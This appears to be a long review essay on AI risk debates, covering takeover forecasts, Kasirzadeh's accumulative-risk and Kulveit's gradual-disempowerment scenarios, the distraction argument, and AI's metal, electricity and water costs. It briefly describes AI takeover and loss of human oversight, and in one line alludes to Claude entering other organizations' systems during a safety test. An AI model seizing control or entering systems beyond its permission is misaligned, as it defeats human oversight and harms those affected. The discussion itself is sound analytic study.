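There is only opinion on how soon the danger might arrive. In November 2026, Hinton and Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training method in which data workers rank a model's answers, both gave alarming answers at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's opening claim of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover, Christiano meant that AI systems would pursue goals and make the decisions, and that even Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI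 board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives Christiano's estimate for the coming year alone and reports that he wants AI labs to stop their work on algorithms immediately. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Hinton said superintelligence is closer than people expected and nobody knows how to control it.

Christiano had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he has ties to the industry, though his call for labs to stop doesn't look like promotion. Nobody can check his 10 percent estimate against past cases. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, is far less worried. Swoboda and colleagues observe that when leading experts disagree this much, at least one group of them must be fundamentally wrong.

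### Who pays for a stronger machine

Critics of extraction can grant that AI is powerful without giving up their argument. The Riemann proof is evidence of what Claude can do, but not of where the metal in the servers came from, what the people who rated the model's answers earned, or who will profit from the next version. Crawford's complaint was about who decides and who bears the burden, and a more capable model does not change that.

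More capable AI can also increase the burden of extraction. If a model saves an engineer a week of work, a company has reason to run it all day, and then to order more chips and power. Microsoft's chief executive made a similar prediction about cheaper AI. On this view, skeptics such as AI Now underestimated how much the industry would extract because they underestimated the technology.

Some recent events fit the pattern the critics describe. Before OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had taken up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one. Scientific American reported that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The organizations whose systems Claude entered also bore part of the burden of a safety test they had never agreed to.

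This rejoinder supports the extractivist account as a description of the industry, but not as a replacement for the question of control. Someone who argues that AI will take more as it grows stronger cannot also rely on AI being weak, and so has to leave both questions open. Some researchers who started from existential risk have reached a similar position.

### Collapse without a superintelligence

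Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Decisive risk is the familiar kind, in which an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently cripples civilization. Accumulative risk builds up from smaller disruptions that each leave society less able to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares it to climate change, where no single emission matters much.

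Kasirzadeh explains the mechanism with systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to others and grows as they react to it. Past a certain threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. In a power grid, for example, the failure of one station can overload the next.

Her main illustration, which does not require a superintelligence, is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake images and tailored propaganda have made public argument almost impossible, and criminals can get into networks through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, and the blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets. People who no longer trust any source of information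 cannot agree on a response, governments turn inward, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In this scenario, harms that critics of present-day AI already document, such as surveillance and job losses, become causes of an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh therefore rejects both camps' habit of treating social and existential risks as separate subjects. She accepts the existential-risk researchers' concern with permanent collapse and would control advanced AI centrally, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. But she rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's view that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. To catch slower catastrophes, she would add regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

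Kasirzadeh answers the possible objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected. She cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is a doubtful example, since the same connections helped to distribute vaccines and most economies recovered. She also says there is no inherent reason to find accumulative collapse less plausible than a sudden takeover. That makes accumulative collapse worth studying, but it doesn't show that either scenario is likely. Computer simulations might help, but she leaves them to future work.

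Her argument hardly mentions mines or aquifers. She lists the massive energy consumption of AI training among the social risks but leaves it out of the scenario, where AI assistants help cities use resources more efficiently. She could easily add a strained electricity supply to the causes of the blackout, but a critic of extraction might not welcome the addition. The people of Maconí lack water whether or not this contributes to a global collapse, and a theory that ranks harms by their contribution to catastrophe would probably place theirs near the bottom.

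The idea has begun to appear in general surveys of AI risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists gradual or accumulative loss of control as a separate category. Its example starts with AI displacing workers until they cannot afford what they need to survive.

### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without a takeover or even a triggering disaster. In its account, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but mostly because they cannot run without people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labor have stayed near 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials,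 any of whom may refuse to cooperate.

AI that does people's work better and more cheaply would remove the need for them. Companies that keep humans in charge would lose to companies that don't, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. Each loss of human influence would make the next one easier. For example, a company that has replaced its workers can use the profits to lobby for rules that favor more automation. Eventually people would have no control over resources or influence over what happens. This could happen even if every AI system did what its operators asked.

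Kulveit and his co-authors borrow from the study of oil exporters to explain what happens to governments. A rentier state lives on payments for its resources and doesn't need to tax its citizens much, so it has less reason to listen to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would be in a similar position. Acosta complained that mines have few ties to the economy around them. In this scenario, an AI industry that needs few workers could have just as few ties to a whole country.

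Kulveit and colleagues also link resource demand directly to loss of control. In the milder version of their scenario, people remain comfortable while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In the severe version, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The economy keeps growing, but people can no longer afford necessities, and suppliers stop serving them. A town that competes with a data center for water already faces something like this on a small scale, but the bidder today is a company with human owners, and a government can still order it to stop.

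Kulveit and his co-authors accept the existential-risk researchers' conclusion that humanity could permanently lose control and perhaps die out, but they reject the assumption that this requires a sudden takeover or an AI that seeks power. They say that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. They agree with the industry's critics that the incentives of companies and states cause much of the damage, and that money buys political influence. The extractivist account usually ends with a few firms in charge, but they doubt that power will stay with the firms' owners, because AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee.

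A critic of extraction would probably attack the premise that today's societies are "fairly aligned" with what people want. Kulveit and his co-authors illustrate it with a consumer in a rich region who can reliably buy coffee, thanks to farmers, shippers and baristas. They concede in a footnote that the coffee trade has its problems, and they do not claim that the present system is just. But many coffee farmers are poor even though the trade depends on them. Being needed seems to protect people only if they also have some bargaining power. The farmers' poverty weakens the premise, but it also makes the prediction more worrying, because people whose work nobody needs may fare even worse.

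It also means disempowerment is nothing new for some people. Kulveit and his co-authors nearly say this when they compare humanity's possible future to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce remarkable art but have little influence in the states around them.

Kulveit and his co-authors admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. They suggest measuring the problem first, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They are wary of relying on redistribution, because people who receive a state income funded by AI profits can still buy food but depend on a government that no longer needs them.

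### The missing opposition

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that these gradual scenarios leave out the people who would fight back. Both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe many feedback loops, but only ones that make matters worse. Jedlička expects organized opposition to slow some of the changes and reverse others. He borrows an image from Roland's book on war and technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

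In Jedlička's account, the belief that superintelligence is close could set off major social conflict before any such system exists, much as a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. He calls a social break of this kind a "social singularity".

Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and his co-authors, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that states with advanced AI might predict and suppress unrest. Kasirzadeh's scenario also includes protests and riots. But he is right that resistance never works in either account, since it either fails or adds to the disorder.

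The literature on extraction includes examples of the opposition he misses, such as the residents of Cerrillos and the Amazon designers who reached out to warehouse workers. None of them needed a forecast about superintelligence to act. Anyone who fears gradual disempowerment has a reason to support them, because a workforce that can strike and a town that can refuse a permit still have the kind of influence that Kulveit and his co-authors expect people to lose. But a company that cannot build in one town may build in another, and local victories would have to spread widely to slow a process driven by competition between states.

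## Does talk of existential risk draw attention away from material harms?

Critics who call talk of existential risk a distraction think it uses up some of the attention and money needed to address material harms. A town that wants to stop a data center from drawing on its aquifer, for example, needs residents who care, money for lawyers and hydrologists, and officials who will put the matter on their agenda.

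Talk of existential risk could draw away public concern, money or official time separately, and each effect needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can test for a loss of concern by showing people warnings about extinction and asking what else worries them. To test for a loss of money, they need several years of grant data and some idea of where the money would otherwise have gone. To measure attention from legislatures and newspapers, they have to count bills, meetings and stories. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, complained in 2023 that playing down existing harms in favor of hypothetical ones shifts resources and legislative attention, a claim that an opinion survey could not disprove.

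### Five headlines about extinction

The best evidence on public concern comes from three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

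One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Other groups read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would not differ between groups.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In February, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

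The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the distraction claim is right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
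| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upward because they tested dozens of hypotheses, and some would have looked true by luck.

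Six of the seven effects are increases, though only the one from February is clearly more than noise. The fall of 0.42 in May is what a critic would expect, and its p-value only just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger June study didn't reproduce it, and that study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale would be surprising. However, participants in May rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while those in June rated all of them.

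The article's title is therefore slightly stronger than its results support. Hoes and Gilardi report finding no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes made a similarly qualified claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The article names bias, misinformation, deepfakes and job losses as immediate harms. It does not mention mining, water or data work, and the result may not apply to them. Most people have heard a good deal about job losses and can imagine losing their own job, so five headlines are unlikely to dislodge that worry. Someone who has barely heard of cobalt mines or content moderators has a weaker opinion, which a new fear might displace more easily, or may have too little concern to displace.

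In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans favorable or unfavorable messages about AI's effect on the environment. The favorable messages made people more optimistic, less keen on regulation and more willing to subsidize AI. Opinion about a material harm can evidently shift, but here it shifted because of good news about the environment rather than fear of another danger. Company promises of green AI therefore seem more likely than warnings of extinction to make people care less about data centers.

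Concern about AI's environmental impacts was common after two years of warnings about existential risk. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports a 2025 poll in which 72 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about those impacts, and 41 percent were at least very concerned.

### Which warnings move people

Extinction can displace other worries only if people find it compelling, and most apparently don't. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential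 risk came last overall and only fourth even among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and his co-authors are campaigners who take existential risk seriously, so the result was unflattering to them. They add that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement. They attribute this to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and the lack of any ordinary experience comparable to an AI takeover. Their test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

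Extinction did worse than other themes, but the method forces a choice between messages, so people may still care about it. In polls the same authors cite, around 60 percent say they worry about losing control of AI. None of the six themes was mining, water or data work. Inequality, the theme closest to the extractivist account, also did badly.

The paper concludes that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to build demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. If campaigners follow this advice, fear of extinction will direct attention toward present harms, but only toward those that test well with American voters, which probably excludes harm to miners in the Congo.

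### Where the money went

A person can worry about both aquifers and extinction, but money a foundation spends on one is not available for the other. A small number of donors and officials also make most of the decisions about grants and laws, and they may not share the public's priorities. Hoes and Gilardi could therefore be right about individuals even if funding shifted away from material harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots as human, draws the same distinction and leaves open the questions of funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

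Funding is lopsided in favor of AI safety. Manifund, a grantmaker that keeps a list of AI safety funders, puts spending by the largest, Coefficient Giving, at $409 million in 2025, with about $1 billion expected in 2026. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* announced in October 2025 that ten American foundations would spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, work and security. That averages $100 million a year, about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving spent in 2025. Neither figure covers all the funding on its side, and AI safety includes work that has little to do with superintelligence.

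A funding gap between work on existential risk and work on present harms does not show that money was diverted from one to the other. Coefficient Giving grew out of effective altruism, and without AI safety its donors would probably have given more to pandemic work or global health, not to unions for content moderators. Foundations that fund work on present harms continued to do so after the warnings of spring 2023. The Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, then $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. It also slightly raised its support for DAIR. Funding therefore did not collapse, though nobody knows whether these grants would have been larger without the warnings.

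Mining and water are missing from the Humanity AI priorities. Talk of existential risk is a poor explanation, because these donors left out the environment even after choosing to concentrate on present harms. Some of the money still reaches environmental work. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $500,000 for AI Now, whose work covers labor and climate, and the same amount for DAIR.

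Researchers' time is harder to trace than grants. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry and it did not rank among the top ten concerns. However, researchers may not work on what worries them most. Someone who fears misinformation most may still take a well-paid job in AI safety.

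Research on water use offers a more direct check on whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from material harms. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) found 31 large-scale estimates, 90 percent of which had appeared since 2023. Few such estimates existed before the warnings about existential risk became loud. Most of the people who write them specialize in energy and the environment, and were never likely to spend their careers on misaligned superintelligence.

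### Summits, bills and news stories

*Big bang, low bar*, an article answering critics of warnings about existential risk, notes that the subject came up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament in 2023. That November, the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality. This is good evidence that existential risk crowded out other concerns at this one event. The organizers replied that an international meeting should deal with international dangers and that other bodies were already handling bias and misinformation, but mineral supply chains are also international.

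Swoboda and colleagues argue that politicians can deal with present harms while others talk about future ones. They cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which addressed bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. They also cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, which he thought might burden the state's AI companies. These examples support the argument well for deepfakes but much less well for the harms in the extractivist account, since they include no measure on mining, water or data workers.

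Swoboda and his co-authors also draw on a 2023 analysis that looked for signs of displacement in Google searches. After the warnings of that spring, searches for "AI ethics" rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they normally vary, and searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half a standard deviation. Interest in AI was growing generally, so the analysis also used a statistical model to isolate the influence of searches about existential risk. That influence was close to zero for most topics, positive for the Algorithmic Justice League, and slightly negative for "AI ethics" and copyright. The model unrealistically assumes that no other event affected both kinds of search. Prominent critics such as Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender also gained Twitter followers faster than before, so the attention may have helped them.

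News coverage gives critics somewhat stronger evidence. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used GPT-4o to sort the harms reported in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent of the articles and environmental risks in 1.86 percent. The gap was widest in right-leaning outlets, where the figures were 9.1 and 0.7 percent.

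Those percentages can support either side. Existential risk goes unmentioned in 93 percent of articles about AI's harms, so it can hardly be what keeps the environment out of those articles. About half the articles dealt with harms to society such as job losses and political deception, and a third with legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. Yet environmental coverage would have been up to five times as large if reporters had written about the environment in every article where they wrote about extinction. Only about 300 articles were counted as environmental, and GPT-4o, which sorted the articles, did a mediocre job, scoring 0.60 where 1 is perfect agreement with human readers.

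The choice of categories affects the results as much as how articles are sorted into them. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, applied a different scheme to articles from six countries. In the United States, 37.3 percent of articles covered "socioeconomic and environmental" risks and 20 percent covered the safety and failures of AI systems. Under this scheme, present harms seem to get much more coverage, but the larger category includes both drained rivers and lost jobs, and the smaller one includes both extinction and chatbot mistakes. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American dailies, likewise found that reporters emphasized current impacts over speculative futures.

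These counts mostly end in 2024, and coverage of water has since grown sharply. According to Masanet, about 8,000 English-language news stories mentioned data centers and water in 2021, compared with more than 24,000 in 2025 and more than 50,000 in the first half of 2026. If talk of extinction were suppressing coverage of the subject, we would not expect this growth.

But the growth does not show that talk of existential risk helped, or even that it did no harm. Coverage could have grown because companies were building far more data centers, more towns were fighting them, and newspapers were running more stories about AI of every kind. Without the warnings, there might have been even more stories in those six months. The three figures also leave out 2023, when the warnings were most prominent, so they would not show a dip that year. The counts may also include stories that only mention water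 in passing, or that quote a company's assurance that it uses very little.

The climate has fared worse than water in news coverage. *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* (Simon, 2026) found that about 10 percent of stories in a database of more than 1,600 English-language outlets mentioned AI between January 2025 and June 2026, while about 2 percent mentioned climate change. Only about 0.05 percent mentioned both, or roughly one AI story in 200. If something is crowding out climate coverage, AI coverage as a whole is a more likely cause than the small part of it that concerns extinction. Even that is a guess, since reporters could have lost interest in the climate for other reasons.

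American officials have responded to the stories about data centers' water use, or perhaps prompted them. Masanet counts more than 120 local, state and federal policies on that water use introduced since January 2025. The Nation (2026) reported in April that some 100 communities in 14 states had imposed moratoriums on new data centers. It also reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill for a six-month national moratorium. The magazine cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 65 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their own community, mainly because of electricity bills.

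### Allies or rivals

Some people go further and argue that different worries about AI reinforce one another. Someone who has learned to distrust AI companies on one subject is more likely to take warnings about another seriously, and rules on disclosure, outside audits or liability could serve both camps. The February experiment fits this view, since headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill does too. Its sponsors want time to study effects on labor and the environment, but a halt to data centers would also slow the training of more powerful models.

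Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who used to make the distraction argument, has said publicly that he was wrong. He changed his mind more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi published. He doesn't think the policy version of the argument has held up either, because people worried about AI safety and people worried about AI ethics have repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

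The critics' best answer is that official attention is scarce, even if public concern is not. A committee can hold only so many hearings, and a summit can cover only so many subjects. Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in their Noema essay that people also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so collective focus can narrow quickly. They worried more about neglect of climate change, pandemics and nuclear war than about neglect of other harms from AI.

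Remedies can compete as well. Swoboda and colleagues are otherwise unsympathetic to the distraction claim, but they concede that someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about existential risk may consider that ineffective. The same goes for material harms, since a new agency staffed to test whether models deceive their operators would be of little use to data workers.

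How much talk of existential risk distracts from a material harm depends on who has authority over that harm. The officials who deal with AI safety tend to handle bias in AI systems too, so the two issues can easily compete for a place in one bill. Water permits usually come from local or regional authorities, mine inspections from mining ministries and wage rules from labor departments, and few of those offices spend any time on superintelligence. Competition for attention is a more serious threat to laws that would hold AI companies responsible for their foreign suppliers, because national legislators, whose agendas are crowded, would have to pass them.

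None of the news counts has a separate category for miners or data workers, so they cannot show whether coverage of either has grown. If it has not, extinction talk is an unconvincing reason, because water went from a specialist topic to 50,000 stories in six months while the same warnings were circulating. People who live near American data centers can vote out a county commissioner, while a content moderator in Nairobi has no vote in the country where her work is sold, and ending the warnings about superintelligence would not give her one.

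## How large are the mineral, electricity and water costs?

Whether 50,000 news stories about data centers and water are too many depends partly on how much water data centers use. AI's use of water, electricity and metals is hard to work out because nearly every published figure covers more than AI. Data centers also stream films and run payrolls, and mines supply other industries. Researchers therefore have to estimate AI's share of a larger total, and different methods give very different answers.

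### Metals without a tonnage

AI servers contain small amounts of many metals. Copper carries the current, gold coats the connectors, tin fixes components to the circuit boards, tantalum is used in capacitors, and gallium in specialized semiconductors. The building that houses the servers contains much more copper, in cables and cooling equipment.

It is much harder to say how many tonnes of material this comes to. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, audited the development of Olmo 3, a family of open language models, in unusual detail, but even they had to approximate the impact of making the hardware, because GPU manufacturers do not disclose it. They took a rough estimate for one chip, spread it over four years of use and assigned their project a share based on the hours it used. On that basis, manufacturing accounted for 172 of the project's 4,251 tonnes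 of greenhouse gas emissions, or 4 percent. This gives some idea of how the emissions from making the chips compare with those from running them, but it does not measure the metal in the chips or the rock that miners moved to get it, which is what Gudynas would want to know.

A participant in a workshop hosted by Carayannis and colleagues pointed out that the answer also depends on what counts as AI. AI uses far more copper if the power line to a data center counts than if only the servers do, and including the line means deciding how much of it to attribute to the nearby town. Gallium is mainly a by-product of turning bauxite into aluminum. Refiners would process nearly as much bauxite if nobody wanted gallium, so it makes little sense to attribute the bauxite mining to AI.

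Most lithium and cobalt goes into rechargeable batteries, above all for electric cars, though both metals appear in many accounts of AI's mining. A data center needs batteries mainly to keep its servers running for the few minutes until its generators start. A center with 100 megawatts of equipment and enough batteries to run it for ten minutes would store about 17 megawatt-hours, as much as 220 electric cars with 75-kilowatt-hour batteries. At seven kilograms of lithium per car, Crawford and Joler's figure for a Tesla, those batteries would contain about a tonne and a half of lithium. An operator that also uses batteries to even out its power demand would need more, while one with lead-acid batteries would need no lithium or cobalt. The lithium ponds at Silver Peak and the cobalt mines of the Congo are therefore good evidence about cars and phones, but they would probably operate much as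 they do now if AI disappeared.

Discarded hardware gives another rough measure of scale. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report published in June (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), projects that AI infrastructure will produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030. Most of a server's weight is ordinary steel, aluminum and plastic, so the tonnage is a poor measure of the scarcer metals. Those metals may be lost. Participants in the Princeton workshop said that old chips go to incinerators because recovering the minerals costs more than they are worth.

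Critics can show that AI depends on mining, but the data are too thin to show how much mining it causes yet. AI probably accounts for a small share of the world's metal demand so far, since AI chips made up less than one percent of high-end chips in 2024. Even a small share can cause serious damage at a particular mine, but showing this requires tracing metal from that mine to AI hardware.

### A third of one percent, and a fifth of Ireland

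Electricity is easier to measure because power companies bill for it. Aczel and her co-authors put data centers' use at 448 terawatt-hours (448 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025. A country that used that much would rank eleventh in the world, between France and Saudi Arabia. Masanet, an engineer at the University of California, Santa Barbara, puts data centers' share of world electricity demand at 1.7 percent in 2025 and perhaps 3 percent by 2030.

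AI used 93 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about a fifth of data centers' total, according to Aczel and colleagues. That is roughly a third of one percent of the world's electricity. If AI's share of data center demand doubles to 40 percent by 2030, as some projections suggest, it will use 378 terawatt-hours, a little over one percent of the world total. On these figures, AI would account for a bit more than half of the growth in data centers' demand.

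Forecasts of data centers' electricity use are uncertain. Masanet cites nine recent projections for American data centers in 2030, which range from 235 terawatt-hours to more than 1,000. Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, put these centers' use in 2024 at 177 to 192 terawatt-hours. Demand would therefore grow modestly in six years under the lowest forecast and more than quintuple under the highest.

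It is also unclear what AI's electricity is used for. Aczel and her co-authors estimate that answering users takes 80 to 90 percent of it and training takes the rest. They also estimate that people send ChatGPT 2.5 billion prompts a day, at a conservative 0.42 watt-hours each. That is 383 gigawatt-hours a year, only 0.4 percent of the 93 terawatt-hours they attribute to AI. Either a typical prompt uses far more than 0.42 watt-hours, or most of the electricity goes to things other than ChatGPT prompts, such as AI features in search engines, image generation and companies' automated systems. A single high-resolution video can take more than 415 watt-hours, about as much as a thousand text prompts.

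Estimates of the electricity used in training are also incomplete. Aczel and her co-authors cite independent analyses that put the training of GPT-4 at 50 to 70 gigawatt-hours, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Morrison and his co-authors measured their own project and found that developing Olmo 3 took about 12.3 gigawatt-hours, of which the final training runs used less than two. The rest went to experiments, failed runs and producing artificial training data. They calculate that, even excluding the data production, the project used about five times as much computing as the final runs alone. Commercial developers may be similar, since a separate analysis of financial disclosures put final runs at 10 to 23 percent of the research computing budget at three large AI companies.

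The UN University report converts these totals into the needs of people in sub-Saharan Africa. It calculates that data centers used enough electricity in 2025 to supply every home in the region for 2.6 years. That implies the average person there uses about 130 kilowatt-hours a year at home, roughly what a 15-watt bulb uses if it is never switched off. The region's limited electricity supply accounts for the 2.6-year figure at least as much as AI's consumption does.

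Data centers used 21 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, up from 5 percent in 2015 and more than all the country's urban households combined. Akinade and colleagues report 22 percent for 2024 and a projection of 32 percent for 2026. The grid operator, EirGrid, has stopped approving new connections around Dublin until 2028. Ordinary cloud computing must explain most of the rise up to 2023, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only in late 2022, but AI is now adding demand to a grid that data centers had already strained.

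Virginia has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, around the town of Ashburn. As their demand for electricity grew, the owners of Clover Power Station, a coal plant in the south of the state, postponed its retirement until 2045. They could have closed it if they had expected demand to stay flat. An industry's share of growth in demand can therefore matter more than its share of the total. Data centers use only 4 to 5 percent of American electricity, but total demand is growing by just 1.2 to 3.3 percent a year, so they account for most of the new demand in many places.

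### Where the water goes

In a conventional data center, air or liquid carries heat from the servers to a loop of chilled water. A refrigeration machine moves the heat to a second loop, which runs to a cooling tower outside. The tower sprays the warm water through a stream of air, and some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. The operator has to replace the water that evaporates, and also has to drain the system regularly because evaporation leaves minerals behind.

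Water withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a source, and water consumption is the part that does not return, mostly because it evaporates. A household consumes little of its water, since most of it goes down the drain to a treatment plant. Akinade and his co-authors report that data centers that use evaporative cooling consume 70 to 90 percent of the water they take in, compared with an average of 12 percent for public water supplies.

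Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same liquid. In its driest form, fans blow outside air over sealed pipes, as in a car's radiator, and nothing evaporates. Filling the pipes takes some water, but Masanet estimates it at no more than about 1.5 million liters for a large center, which eight American homes would use indoors in a year. However, some closed-loop systems spray water over the outside of the pipes, and a center can have sealed pipes around its chips and an evaporating tower on the roof. If a company promises closed-loop cooling, a town council would still need to ask how the heat leaves the building to know whether the center will use much water.

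Dry cooling has usually used more electricity, because the refrigeration has to work harder in hot weather. Google accepted this in Uruguay, where it switched a planned data center to air cooling after a severe drought and public opposition. The extra electricity use may shrink with newer AI equipment, some of which can run on coolant as warm as 45°C. Outside air of up to about 40°C can cool the coolant to that temperature without refrigeration, which makes dry cooling practical in most climates for most of the year. A new AI center could well use less water per unit of computing than the older centers that critics have studied.

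Power plants use water too, because steam plants need cooling and reservoirs behind dams lose water to evaporation. Researchers call this indirect use, and it usually exceeds the water used at the data center. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) reports an estimate by two Harvard researchers, Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici, that 472 large American data centers account for about 300 billion liters a year, roughly three-quarters of it for generating their electricity. The computers used for Olmo 3 had closed-loop cooling, and Morrison and colleagues counted no on-site water use. Their total was still 15,887 cubic meters, or nearly 16 million liters, almost all of it used at power plants.

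Jonathan Koomey, who has studied the energy use of computing for decades, told WIRED that he increasingly thinks the water used to generate a data center's electricity should not count, because hardly anyone counts it for other industries. He has a point, since a comparison with a golf course is unfair if only the data center's total includes this indirect use. But leaving it out would make a dry-cooled center appear to use no water, even if its electricity came from a power plant in a desert. The simplest remedy is to report direct and indirect use separately, since the water may come from rivers hundreds of kilometers apart.

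Hydropower makes indirect water use especially hard to estimate. A reservoir may also irrigate fields and prevent floods, and some of the water would have evaporated without the dam. In the American data that Masanet cites, attributing all the evaporation to electricity gives 84 liters per kilowatt-hour. Subtracting what would have evaporated anyway and dividing the rest equally among the reservoir's uses gives 4.3, about a twentieth as much.

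### A 24-fold gap

Masanet's October 2026 review shows how far such choices can move a total. He went through 31 studies of data centers' water use and proposed 14 good practices for future ones. To show why they are needed, he worked out two totals for the United States in 2030. He started from a low and a high forecast of electricity demand, and combined them with the lowest and highest assumptions about cooling and power plants that he found in the American studies. The calculation is short:

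water = *E* × (*W* + *P* × *G*)

*E* is the electricity the computers use, and *W* is the water the center consumes on site per kilowatt-hour of *E*. *P* is the ratio of the whole building's electricity use to the computers' use, so a value of 1.5 means that cooling and other equipment use half as much electricity as the computers. *G* is the water power plants consume per kilowatt-hour they generate. Multiplying out gives the totals in the last three rows.

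| United States, 2030 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| *E*, computers' electricity (terawatt-hours) | 295 | 612 |
| *W*, on-site water (liters per kilowatt-hour) | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| *P*, building's electricity ÷ computers' electricity | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| *G*, power plant water (liters per kilowatt-hour) | 1.11 | 7.6 |
| On-site water (billion liters) | 65 | 1,530 |
| Power plant water (billion liters) | 340 | 8,140 |
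| Total (billion liters) | 405 | 9,670 |

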